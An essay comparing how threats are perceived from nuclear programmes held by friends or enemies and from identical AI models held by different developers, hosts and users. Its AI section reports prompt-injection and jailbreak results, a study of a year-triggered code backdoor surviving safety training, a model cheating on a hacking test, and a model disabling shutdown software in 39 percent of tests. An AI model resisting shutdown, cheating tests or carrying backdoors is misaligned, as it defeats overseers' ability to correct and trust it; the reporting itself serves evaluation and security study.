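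The officials who worried about the Shah's successor reasoned much as Copeland thinks prudent leaders should. The Shah lost power in early 1979, before the two countries had signed the agreement.

Friendship did affect what the United States was prepared to do. Ford and Carter were willing to sell reactors to Iran under tight controls. Later presidents imposed sanctions, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian enrichment sites. The Shah and the Islamic Republic both argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave Iran a right to nuclear technology and that its oil would eventually run out.

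But Iran's nuclear programme also changed. Byrne and Burr (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, compare the talks of the 1970s with the agreement that Iran reached with six powers in July 2015. In the 1970s Washington was trying to stop Iran from acquiring any ability to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium. By 2015 Iran knew how to enrich uranium and had built facilities in secret, and its revolutionaries had held American diplomats hostage for over a year. A rationalist would expect each of these facts to increase alarm, so it is hard to say how much the end of the friendship added to it.

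Both American governments nevertheless settled for restricting the programme instead of abolishing it. Carter's draft ran to 26 pages and the 2015 agreement to 159. Distrust may explain some of the difference, though negotiators also need more pages to limit enrichment plants that already exist.

### China's bomb

China's nuclear arsenal grew while American fear of it declined. John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, quote the director of his arms control agency, who remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to put pressure on China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air strikes, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

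Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would help stop China from getting nuclear weapons, only months after Soviet missiles in Cuba had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. His administration proposed to work with an enemy that had thousands of warheads against another that had none. Both were enemies, so enmity alone can't explain the choice. American specialists thought Soviet leaders took the danger of nuclear escalation more seriously than Mao Zedong did, which is a judgement about how each would behave. Geography and power may have mattered too, because little could be done about an arsenal that already existed.

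The Soviet government wasn't interested. Meanwhile Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist in the State Department, studied what China would do with a bomb. He expected it to continue its current activities, such as probing operations and small border wars, and concluded that "present policies require no change", according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). In April 1964 his superior, Walt Rostow, sent Robert Johnson's paper on attacking China's nuclear sites to the White House. In the covering memo, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Rostow described the paper as the broad consensus of an interdepartmental group.

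On 15 September 1964, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a nuclear weapon than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The president agreed the same day, and China exploded its first device a month later. Burr and Richelson think Johnson had tacitly decided to accept the Chinese bomb.

That was more than seven years before Richard Nixon went to China. In between, the United States fought in Vietnam partly to contain China and opposed giving Beijing a seat at the United Nations. The countries were still enemies, so friendship can't explain the first step towards acceptance. Better analysis was probably one reason for it. The coming election was another, since Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace and badly wanted to avoid a war with China. But Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, demanded strikes on the nuclear sites, and in 1965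 American naval officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage.

The relationship began to change in 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border. That year a KGB officer asked an American how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities, according to the National Security Archive. Nixon and Kissinger saw an opportunity. In February 1972, during Nixon's visit to Beijing, Kissinger gave Chinese officials a top secret intelligence briefing on the Soviet forces facing them (Burr 2003, *Nixon's Trip to China*). China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then, so the United States was treating it as much more of a friend even though its arsenal had become more dangerous.

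Military planners were slower to change their view of China. Nautilus Institute's *1972 CINCPAC China Assessment* reports that in the year of Nixon's visit, the American command in the Pacific raised its assessment of the Chinese threat to a level comparable with the Soviet Union, because it expected China to become a major nuclear power. A 1981 Pentagon study found relations unusually stable but warned that China might again become "antagonistic toward the United States" (Nautilus Institute, *US Nuclear Weapons Policy Towards China*, 2012). The United States did not remove China from its main nuclear war plan until 1982, when it did so to reflect what the Federation of American Scientists describes as China's new status as a partner against the Soviet Union.

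The partnership didn't last long after its purpose disappeared. In November 1997, six years after the Soviet collapse, Clinton ordered planners to widen nuclear targeting against China again, according to the Nautilus Institute. A rationalist can explain the whole sequence by the United States and China's shared interest in restraining the Soviet Union. Wendt would call that a relationship too, but one the two states had accepted because it served their interests, without either having to stop seeing the other as a potential enemy.

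### India, Iran and the limits of democracy

India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, yet in 2008 the United States signed an agreement to trade civilian nuclear technology with it. India opened some of its reactors to inspectors but kept its weapons and military reactors. Around the same time, the United States was trying to make Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, stop enriching uranium.

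Jarrod Hayes, a scholar of international relations, attributes part of this contrast to democracy. In *Identity and Securitization in the Democratic Peace* (2009), he argues that Americans saw India, but not Iran, as a fellow democracy, which made it hard for their leaders to present India's weapons as an existential threat. A later article by Hayes examines the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. Nixon and Kissinger were hostile to India, but Duck of Minerva's *Constructing the Democratic Peace* explains that they could not persuade the public that it threatened the United States.

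The 1971 case is good evidence that leaders can't securitise whatever they like. But the audience had another reason to doubt that India was a threat, because India was fighting Pakistan and had neither the means nor any apparent wish to attack America. A sceptical public would have rejected the claim even if India had been a dictatorship.

Hayes doesn't think that just any shared identity is enough. In an interview with KGOU (2015), an Oklahoma radio station, he said that the United States shared a stronger economic identity with China than with India. He thought this helped relations less than a shared democratic identity because capitalism is more of a zero-sum contest, while politicians who lose an election can win the next one. This makes the theory more precise but also brings it closer to rationalism. If democracy reassures people because democrats are used to losing peacefully, then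 the people reassured are treating democracy as evidence of how a country will behave.

Democracy alone doesn't explain why American policy changed so much in the ten years after India's 1998 nuclear tests. India was a democracy in both 1974 and 1998, and the United States still imposed sanctions on it after the 1998 tests. China's growing power is an obvious possible reason for the later change, since it made India more useful to Washington. Hayes could reply that he is explaining why India never became an existential threat, not why it became a partner. That distinction is fair, and the 1998 sanctions were much less severe than a threat to bomb Indian reactors.

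Pakistan is a harder case for him. It also had nuclear weapons, and General Pervez Musharraf had seized power there in 1999. In 2004, the year Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, the United States named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally because it needed its help in Afghanistan. Washington thus did not treat a military government as an existential threat, even though that government had given it real grounds for alarm. Pakistan didn't get a nuclear agreement like India's, but Khan's sales could explain this just as well as the coup does.

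Iran raises a different problem because it holds elections, although unelected clerics decide who may stand. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Hayes's article, observers can exclude a nominally democratic state from the community of democracies if its behaviour doesn't fit. This is plausible, but open to the same charge of circularity as Wendt's argument, because Americans may decide that a country isn't really democratic only after it starts to seem threatening.

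### Race and the Anglo-Japanese alliance

Britain and Japan became allies in 1902, mainly because both were worried about Russia. They agreed to end the alliance in 1921, and it lapsed in 1923. Zoltán Búzás argues in *The Color of Threat* (2013) that race helped destroy it. In his theory, under certain conditions, racial difference makes another state seem more threatening and racial similarity makes it seem less so. A summary of *Race and International Politics*, a dissertation that makes the same case, attributes the fear of Japan mainly to Americans, with Britain going along.

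Britain's treatment of the American and Japanese navies provides some support for the idea that a weapon's perceived threat depends on who holds it. The United States was building a fleet that could have overtaken the Royal Navy, so judged by ships alone, it was the greater danger to Britain. Yet at the Washington conference of 1921–22, Britain accepted equality with the American fleet, while Japan had to accept three-fifths of the strength of either. Britain also gave up its alliance with Japan, which had lasted nearly twenty years.

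However, Britain had strategic reasons to prefer the Americans. It owed them a great deal of money, couldn't afford to outbuild them, and would have had trouble defending Canada. An essay from NACBS, the North American Conference on British Studies, quotes Grey as saying that even in 1914 the British "dared not risk offending the United States". It says officials in 1921 thought Japan might become a threat later but saw the United States as the more pressing problem. On this account, British leaders chose the Americans because American power worried them more than Japan's did.

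Race also didn't change between 1902 and 1921. Britain had allied with the same people it later abandoned, so racial difference can help explain the break only in combination with something that did change. By 1921, Russia had collapsed, Germany had lost its fleet, and Japan had enlarged its navy and made sweeping demands on China. Búzás's phrase "under certain conditions" allows for these developments, but they would have strained the alliance even without racial difference.

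The friendship may have been weaker than people later remembered. Antony Best argues in *The 'ghost' of the Anglo-Japanese Alliance* that the alliance's reputation as a particularly close partnership is a myth, which the British right promoted between the wars and memoirs reinforced after 1945. Racial prejudice was common among American and British leaders at the time, and it probably made Japan's new ships look more sinister to Americans. But it is difficult to show that Britain would have kept the alliance without that prejudice.

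The dissertation applies the same theory to China's bomb, arguing that prejudices about Chinese aggression and irrationality inflated American fears. That could help explain why Kennedy was more willing to trust Moscow than Beijing, but not why Johnson's administration calmed down so soon afterwards, when China had the bomb and American prejudices had presumably changed little.

### Friends whose bombs Washington didn't want

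The United States has often worked hard to stop its friends from getting the bomb, which suggests that people don't judge a weapon only by their relationship with its owner. Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has been a distinct aim of American policy since the 1940s. The measures ranged from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions and threats of force. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, Washington applied them "to friend and foe alike", often regardless of alliances.

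In 1963 the diplomat W. Averell Harriman suggested to Kennedy that the Americans and Soviets reach an understanding to keep nuclear weapons from both West Germany, a friend of the United States, and China, an enemy. West Germany was by then a member of NATO with hundreds of thousands of allied troops on its soil. Burr and Richelson note that Harriman, like the Soviets, found the idea of a nuclear-armed Germany daunting.

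In 1961, George McGhee, who directed policy planning at the State Department, proposed that the United States encourage and perhaps help India to test a bomb before China did. His proposal is what one would expect if friendship made a weapon welcome, but Dean Rusk vetoed even a cautious inquiry, warning that it would start the United States "down a jungle path from which I see no exit".

Washington was tougher with some allies in the following decade. It pressed South Korea into cancelling the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976, and it made Taiwan abandon suspicious nuclear work in the 1970s and again in 1988. Both depended on American protection, which gave Washington leverage it lacked over China. Bell (2023) counts West Germany and South Korea among the successes of this policy. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* finds a more mixed record in four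 cases from the 1970s, partly because non-proliferation competed with Washington's other interests.

During the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. American presidents certified each year from 1985 to 1989 that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which allowed aid to continue. In 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, George H. W. Bush declined to certify this, and most of the aid stopped. Pakistan's nuclear programme had advanced in the meantime, but the country's declining usefulness to the United States surely made the decision easier.

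Gavin's evidence shows that Americans didn't welcome proliferation even among friends, but not that they feared an attack by those friends. Washington could object to a South Korean bomb because Japan might copy it, because South Korea might start a war with the North that drew in American troops, or because an ally with its own deterrent would depend less on the United States. Officials may also have worried that a friendly government could fall. A rationalist can count all of these as expected harms without assuming that South Korea would ever attack the United States.

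The relationship seems to have affected how the United States tried to stop a country from building the bomb more than whether it objected. It offered its allies protection as a reason not to build the bomb, and threatened to withdraw that protection if they did. It considered bombing the facilities of China, and later those of North Korea and Iran. Leverage also differed along with friendship, since a government has no need to bomb a country that will give in when it threatens to withdraw its troops. But the number of reactors each country had seems a very unlikely explanation for the pattern.

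### Europe and American power since 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States had the world's strongest armed forces and a stockpile of about 3,700 nuclear warheads, much as it had a year earlier. That month he refused to rule out using military force to gain control of Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, which is a NATO ally.

Denmark's military intelligence service said in its annual assessment in December 2025 that the United States was using economic pressure, including threats of high tariffs, to get its way, and no longer ruled out military force even against allies. The service still regarded Russia as the main military danger to the region. In January 2026 Trump renewed his demand for Greenland. Several European governments sent small groups of soldiers there, and he threatened those countries with tariffs. He then said in Davos that he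 would not use force.

Public opinion had changed too. In YouGov's polls, the share of Danes with a favourable view of the United States fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 20 percent in March 2025. In a November 2025 poll for the European Council on Foreign Relations, only about one in six people across the EU countries surveyed called the United States an ally that shared their interests and values. The most common answer was that it was a necessary partner. These questions measure warmth towards a country more than fear of its weapons, and people can dislike a government without expecting it to attack them.

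Most European governments probably worried most that the Americans would abandon them or use their dependence against them. In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing some intelligence with Ukraine. European politicians began asking whether it could also disable their American-made F-35 fighters by withholding software and spare parts, though the Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch". The same aircraft had seemed an advantage of the alliance a few months before. Friedrich Merz, about to become German chancellor, said he wanted Europe to become independent of the United States step by step.

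A rationalist can easily explain this, because a president who talks about taking an ally's territory gives new evidence of his intentions. A constructivist would say that Trump damaged the shared knowledge that had made American power seem harmless. Denmark offers a small test of whether allies update their views steadily or rely on habit until something shocks them. When Trump offered to buy Greenland in 2019, the Danish prime minister called the idea absurd, and cooperation continued much as before. The sharp change came only in 2025, which looks more like habit breaking down than steady updating. But an offer to buy territory is much weaker evidence of hostility than a refusal to rule out seizing it, so Danes who were carefully updating their estimate of the American threat might have reacted the same way.

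## The same AI model in different hands

Two copies of an AI model can be identical, whereas no two countries' arsenals match in every respect. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to its input. Some developers publish this file, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Identical copies have the same weights, so the weights can't explain why people might fear one copy more than another.

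However, the weights are only one part of a holder's capability. Whoever runs a model also builds a system around it, which may include filters that block dangerous requests and tools such as a web browser. The organisation behind the system supplies computing power, staff and access to possible targets. Two holders of the same weights are equally capable only if their systems and organisations match too.

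### Equal scores and unequal holders

People usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. One benchmark, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. When the American company Anthropic ran this test, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). This gap of 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

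A model's benchmark score depends on the tools and information people give it as well as its weights. On the CyberGym benchmark, one model using the same tools succeeded 3.45 percent of the time when researchers gave it the least information about each flaw and 17.12 percent when they gave it the most, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* concludes that nobody can assess a model's risk without considering its tools, environment and instructions.

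The organisation matters at least as much. If each attempt at an attack had an independent 12 percent chance of success, a group with enough computing power for 20 attempts would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 12 percent for a group limited to one. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model will fail on some flaws however many times it is run, but more computing power still helps.

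Skilled staff may be scarcer than computing power. In another of Anthropic's tests, Kumari reports, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of model time, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of human attention. A thousand such jobs would cost only $20,400 but need 333 hours of skilled people's attention. A foreign intelligence service has such people, unlike most criminals with the same weights.

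A score also doesn't show whether a holder can reach a real target. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes had Kimi K3, a Chinese model, attack a simulated company network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. But the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A holder who already has a spy inside a company is closer to these conditions than one who doesn't.

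Even the weights' own contribution is hard to measure. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model cheated when the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills, so its scores may overstate what it can do. The choice of test matters too. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it performed like one released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't have picked them to make the model look bad.

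### One DeepSeek model and two hosts

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so other companies can run them without its help. Gizmodo reported in April 2025 that Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity were hosting its R1 model on their own cloud platforms, while people who visited DeepSeek's website used a version running in China. An American who worries about only one of these versions must be worrying about who hosts it.

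Some reasons for judging the same model differently depending on who runs it are good. The State of Tennessee warned in a security assessment that DeepSeek's service sent users' inputs, keystroke patterns and device details to Chinese servers, and that Chinese law requires companies to share data the government requests. A congressional report quoted by CyberScoop called the website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". Neither concern applies if an American company runs the weights on its own servers, because a file of numbers can't send data anywhere by itself.

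Other worries come with the weights, whoever runs them:

| Worry | DeepSeek runs the model | An American company runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' data goes to servers in China | Yes | No, if its servers are elsewhere |
| The Chinese government can compel the host | Yes | Much less easily |
| The American government can compel the host | Much less easily | Yes |
| Training has given the model a political bias | Yes | Yes, unless the host retrains it |
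| Attackers can easily manipulate the model | Yes | Yes, though the host can add filters |
| The developer has hidden harmful behaviour in the model | Possibly | Possibly |

As the third row shows, moving the model to another host doesn't reassure everyone. American law can require American companies to hand over data, even data they store abroad, so a Chinese user has a similar reason to prefer the Chinese host. A European might trust neither host and run the model herself.

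### What tests of Chinese models have found

CAISI's evaluations are good evidence about concerns with the model weights themselves, because CAISI ran the models on hardware it chose. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models used locally run weights rather than DeepSeek's service, so DeepSeek's servers can't have caused the results.

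Some of CAISI's findings concerned security. An attacker can sometimes hijack an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, by hiding instructions in an email or document that it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. Under a common jailbreaking technique (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

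These flaws make a model more dangerous to use, but they are weak evidence that its developer is hostile. Anyone can exploit a model that is easy to hijack, including criminals who want to rob Chinese companies. The more likely explanation is that DeepSeek spent less effort on security than its American competitors did.

A model's Chinese origin is also a poor guide to whether it has these flaws. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It withstood more rounds of tailored attacks than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help build an attack when the request didn't state a malicious purpose. An observer who still thinks all Chinese models are as insecure as DeepSeek's were in 2025 is judging them by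 nationality despite having better evidence available.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the systems around the models. In the security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their companies' added filters on, as the public uses them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloaded the weights would get them. This fairly compares what users get by default, but it understates how safe GLM-5.2 could be if a careful American host added its own filters. CAISI also warns that the developers' own services might give different results.

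Bias is more likely to be something a Chinese developer has put into a model on purpose, or because its government requires it. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were still fairly low. According to Ticong, DeepSeek V3.1 went along with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. In a later test with different questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English. A bias in the weights can therefore matter more or less depending on who the host's users are.

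These tests looked only for Chinese narratives. An American model that repeated the US government's misleading claims would have passed, so the results show that Chinese models have a Chinese bias, but not that they are more biased overall than American ones. A host can also try to reduce a model's bias. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, a study of DeepSeek's foreign-policy leanings, advises national security organisations to keep testing the models they use and to retrain them on expert-selected material.

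When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". His label classified the models by the relationship between their countries, which none of the 19 benchmarks measured. This doesn't discredit the measurements, since the American models were given the same tests, but it does suggest that his department had a view of the holder before it had the results.

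Testers with no such rivalry have also found problems. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 through DeepSeek's own service. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model was safer than earlier versions, but when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Because Fangcun is Chinese, its criticism is very unlikely to come from suspicion of Chinese companies.

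An Israeli company, A Security, tested the same model on finding flaws in websites, and the model beat the American ones in the comparison. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that the testers had to change hosting provider after problems in earlier runs. The host can thus affect how well a model works as well as how far people trust it.

### The suspicion that remains

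Suppose an American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers, adds good filters and corrects the model's bias. One reason for suspicion remains, because the developer may have trained the model to do something harmful only in rare circumstances. Such a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, is technically possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

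Testing doesn't help much if the tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a developer has planted one, and that testing would reveal it 20 percent of the time. If the tests find nothing, her estimate should fall only to about 4 percent. For a developer she trusts, her estimate might start at 0.1 percent and fall to 0.08 percent. She would still think a backdoor about 50 times as likely in the first developer's model as in the second's, almost entirely because of who made them. If the tests could find 90 percent of backdoors, the first estimate would fall to about 0.5 percent. Better tests would therefore make the developer's identity matter less.

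In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China argue that a company using a Chinese model also brings in the influence of its developers. They compare such models with Huawei's telephone equipment and DJI's drones, which spread through the United States because they were cheap and later cost billions of dollars to remove. A model may also be hard to replace once a company has built its products on it. The comparison is weaker when it comes to control, because a manufacturer can send new software to a drone it has sold, but a developer can't alter weights that someone else has already downloaded.

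The committees can remain suspicious of a model after it is retrained, as well as after it moves to a new host. The American company Anysphere built its model Composer 2 from the Chinese model Kimi. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), building products on "Chinese Communist AI models" threatens infrastructure that Americans use every day. The statement applies the phrase to companies as different as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A rationalist could defend this grouping because the same government can put pressure on all of them, but it would then matter what each developer had done to make its models easier to check.

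DeepSeek commissioned a safety evaluation of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings and that the fee didn't depend on them. A developer with something to hide would be less willing to accept those terms, so DeepSeek's acceptance is some evidence that it isn't hiding anything, although it still chose the evaluator. An observer whose opinion doesn't change at all after steps like this is probably relying on an enemy image.

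The House Homeland Security Committee also cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks, in which an attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This case involves a different holder, a stranger using published weights, and an equally capable model from California would have posed the same danger.

### Who gets the version with fewer safeguards

A developer that keeps its weights secret can still give different users different versions of the same model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026, are reportedly one model with different safeguards. OpenAI similarly planned to loosen GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards for users in a programme called Daybreak. In these cases the developer decides which users can safely have a capability.

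Both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the users Anthropic admitted to the earlier Mythos Preview as "trusted cyber defenders", meaning organisations that look for flaws to fix them. Those users found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

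Registration and the labels "defender" and "trusted" don't measure intention directly. Registration identifies an organisation, which makes misuse easier to trace and so may deter it. "Defender" describes a job, and people with that job usually have good intentions and the skill to fix the flaws they find. "Trusted" conveys Anthropic's judgment but not the criteria behind it.

Other restrictions are more openly based on nationality. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, from using any of its models if they are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. It said the law in such countries could compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The rule depends on who could put pressure on a user, regardless of how the user has behaved.

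Alliances may also affect who gets access to a model. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, they used versions of the American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. Both institutes are skilled testers, but CAISI is part of the American government and UK AISI is part of a close ally's, so their access doesn't show whether skill or alliance mattered more. A good test would be whether an equally skilled institute in Beijing could get the same access, or one in India or Indonesia, which are neither treaty allies nor rivals of the United States.

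Even crude sorting of users can make good sense. Suppose that 1,000 organisations apply and 10 of them want to carry out attacks. If the company rejects nine of the attackers and a fifth of the honest applicants, it admits one attacker and 792 honest organisations. The share of attackers falls from 1 percent of applicants to about 0.13 percent of those admitted, but 198 honest organisations are refused access. A company can also withdraw access from a user who misbehaves.

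Suppose the company rejects a whole nationality instead. Of the applicants, 200 come from a rival country and four of these are attackers, while six of the other 800 are. Rejecting the rival country's applicants keeps out 49 honest organisations for every attacker, compared with about 132 for rejecting everyone else. The company should admit both groups if an attacker does less harm than 49 honest organisations do good, and neither group if an attacker does more harm than 132 do good. Rejecting only the rival's applicants makes sense only if the harm falls between those limits. These numbers are invented, and a company without real ones can easily set the limits to suit its sympathies.

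Nationality should also matter less once the company knows more about an applicant. If an organisation from a rival country has a long record of reporting flaws to the people who can fix them, that record is better evidence of its intentions than where it is based. A company that still rejects it may be worried about what the rival government could force the organisation to do later, which is a version of Copeland's point about future intentions. But the American government can also put pressure on American companies, and it has hackers too. If the company ignores this, it is judging users by whose side they are on as well as by how risky they are. Some Americans would call that proper because they want their own country to have the advantage, but it is still a preference for a group, and the company should defend it as one.

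Z.ai also restricted its model to selected users, but only briefly. In August 2026 it said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during that time, and then Z.ai published the weights for everyone. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for a competitor, but other evaluations support their main finding about the model's capability. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

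The release weakened the case for restricting Mythos Preview. The restriction had given defenders a head start of under five months, after which an attacker whom Anthropic had rejected could download a similar model. This argument doesn't yet apply to newer restricted models that are ahead of GLM-5.3. But for honest organisations that fail the checks, the obvious alternative may now be a Chinese model. An aide to the House committees' investigation, quoted by Slashdot, said the committees were examining whether American cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. If they do, American vetting will push some of them towards models the committees distrust.

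## How AI held by other states is perceived

The best evidence on nuclear weapons comes from experiments in which researchers described the same weapons programme but changed its owner. For AI held by states, most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys and government decisions, which are harder to interpret because the countries involved also differ in their laws, military strength and past conduct.

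### Trust in other powers

In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). A median of 55 percent trusted their own government, about the same share as trusted the EU (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, 2025). Only 13 percent of Americans and 7 percent of Japanese trusted China.

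People judging by the rules in force would probably have ranked China above the United States. China had binding national rules for generative AI from August 2023, while the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. Many people's answers probably depended partly on how much they liked each power. In Turkey, 57 percent of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. For China the figures were 55 and 21 percent, so Turks who liked a power trusted it about equally whether it was the United States or China.

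Group loyalties seem to matter within countries too. Among Australians, 53 percent of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 percent of those on the left. A rationalist could reply that a favourable view of a country often fairly reflects how it has behaved, and that the two groups weighed the evidence differently.

Pew's question also doesn't measure perceived threat, because someone could trust China to control its AI companies effectively and still fear what the Chinese government would do with their models.

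*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world.

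In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI. In Britain and the United States, support was higher among people who trusted the United States more. These results would make sense if Europeans want military AI as protection against Russia and the British see American power as protecting them too.

However, these links are weak. In the four European countries, each extra point of distrust in Russia went with about 0.05 points more support, so the most distrustful people were about 0.3 points more supportive than the most trusting. The same calculation for belief in the benefits of AI gives a difference of 2.7 points. Trust in China had no clear link with support anywhere, even in Taiwan, where one might expect the strongest link. Jungherr and colleagues also had not planned to analyse the three powers separately when they registered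 the study.

In the survey, people who saw AI as riskier supported its military use slightly more, although the researchers had expected them to oppose it. The researchers suggest that this may reflect a security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous want their own armed forces to have it because other countries will. They also suggest that people who see great risks in AI may simply think it is powerful. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

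Neither survey asked about the same AI capability with different holders. Pew named three powers that regulate AI differently, and Jungherr and colleagues asked about "the military" without describing the same system as held by Russia and by the United States.

Perceived threat also depends on how capable people think the holder is. In a Pew survey that Seth and Quaggin reported for the *South China Morning Post* in 2026, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought they were level, and 33 percent weren't sure. CAISI had found in tests that DeepSeek's best model was months behind the leading American ones, so many Americans seem to have overestimated China if they were thinking of language models, though they may have been thinking of robots or factories. If distrust of a country also makes its technology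 look more advanced, then perceptions of capability and intention aren't independent, and estimating perceived threat by simply multiplying probability by harm would miss the connection.

### One chatbot with two nationalities

One experiment did vary the holder. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot. They told some it was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Everyone actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against their initial position. The topic was either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

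Before the conversation, participants rated how competent they expected the model to be and how far they trusted its honesty and goodwill. The label made no difference to expected competence, but participants trusted the "Chinese" model's honesty and goodwill less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the "American" model would be more trusting about 57 percent of the time.

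This result matches the distinction between capability and intention, since participants thought the two models were equally able but had less confidence in the Chinese model's purpose. The result doesn't show whether they were reacting to China as an outsider or inferring something about the company. A reader who learns that a company is Chinese may also think of Chinese data laws or censorship, so the labels could convey more than nationality.

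The lower trust had no detectable effect on the debate. On average, participants moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position, and the label did not reliably change how far they moved. Only 10 of their 1,209 contributions to the debates disparaged the AI or its origin. The experiment was large enough that an effect bigger than about 0.28 standard deviations is unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one.

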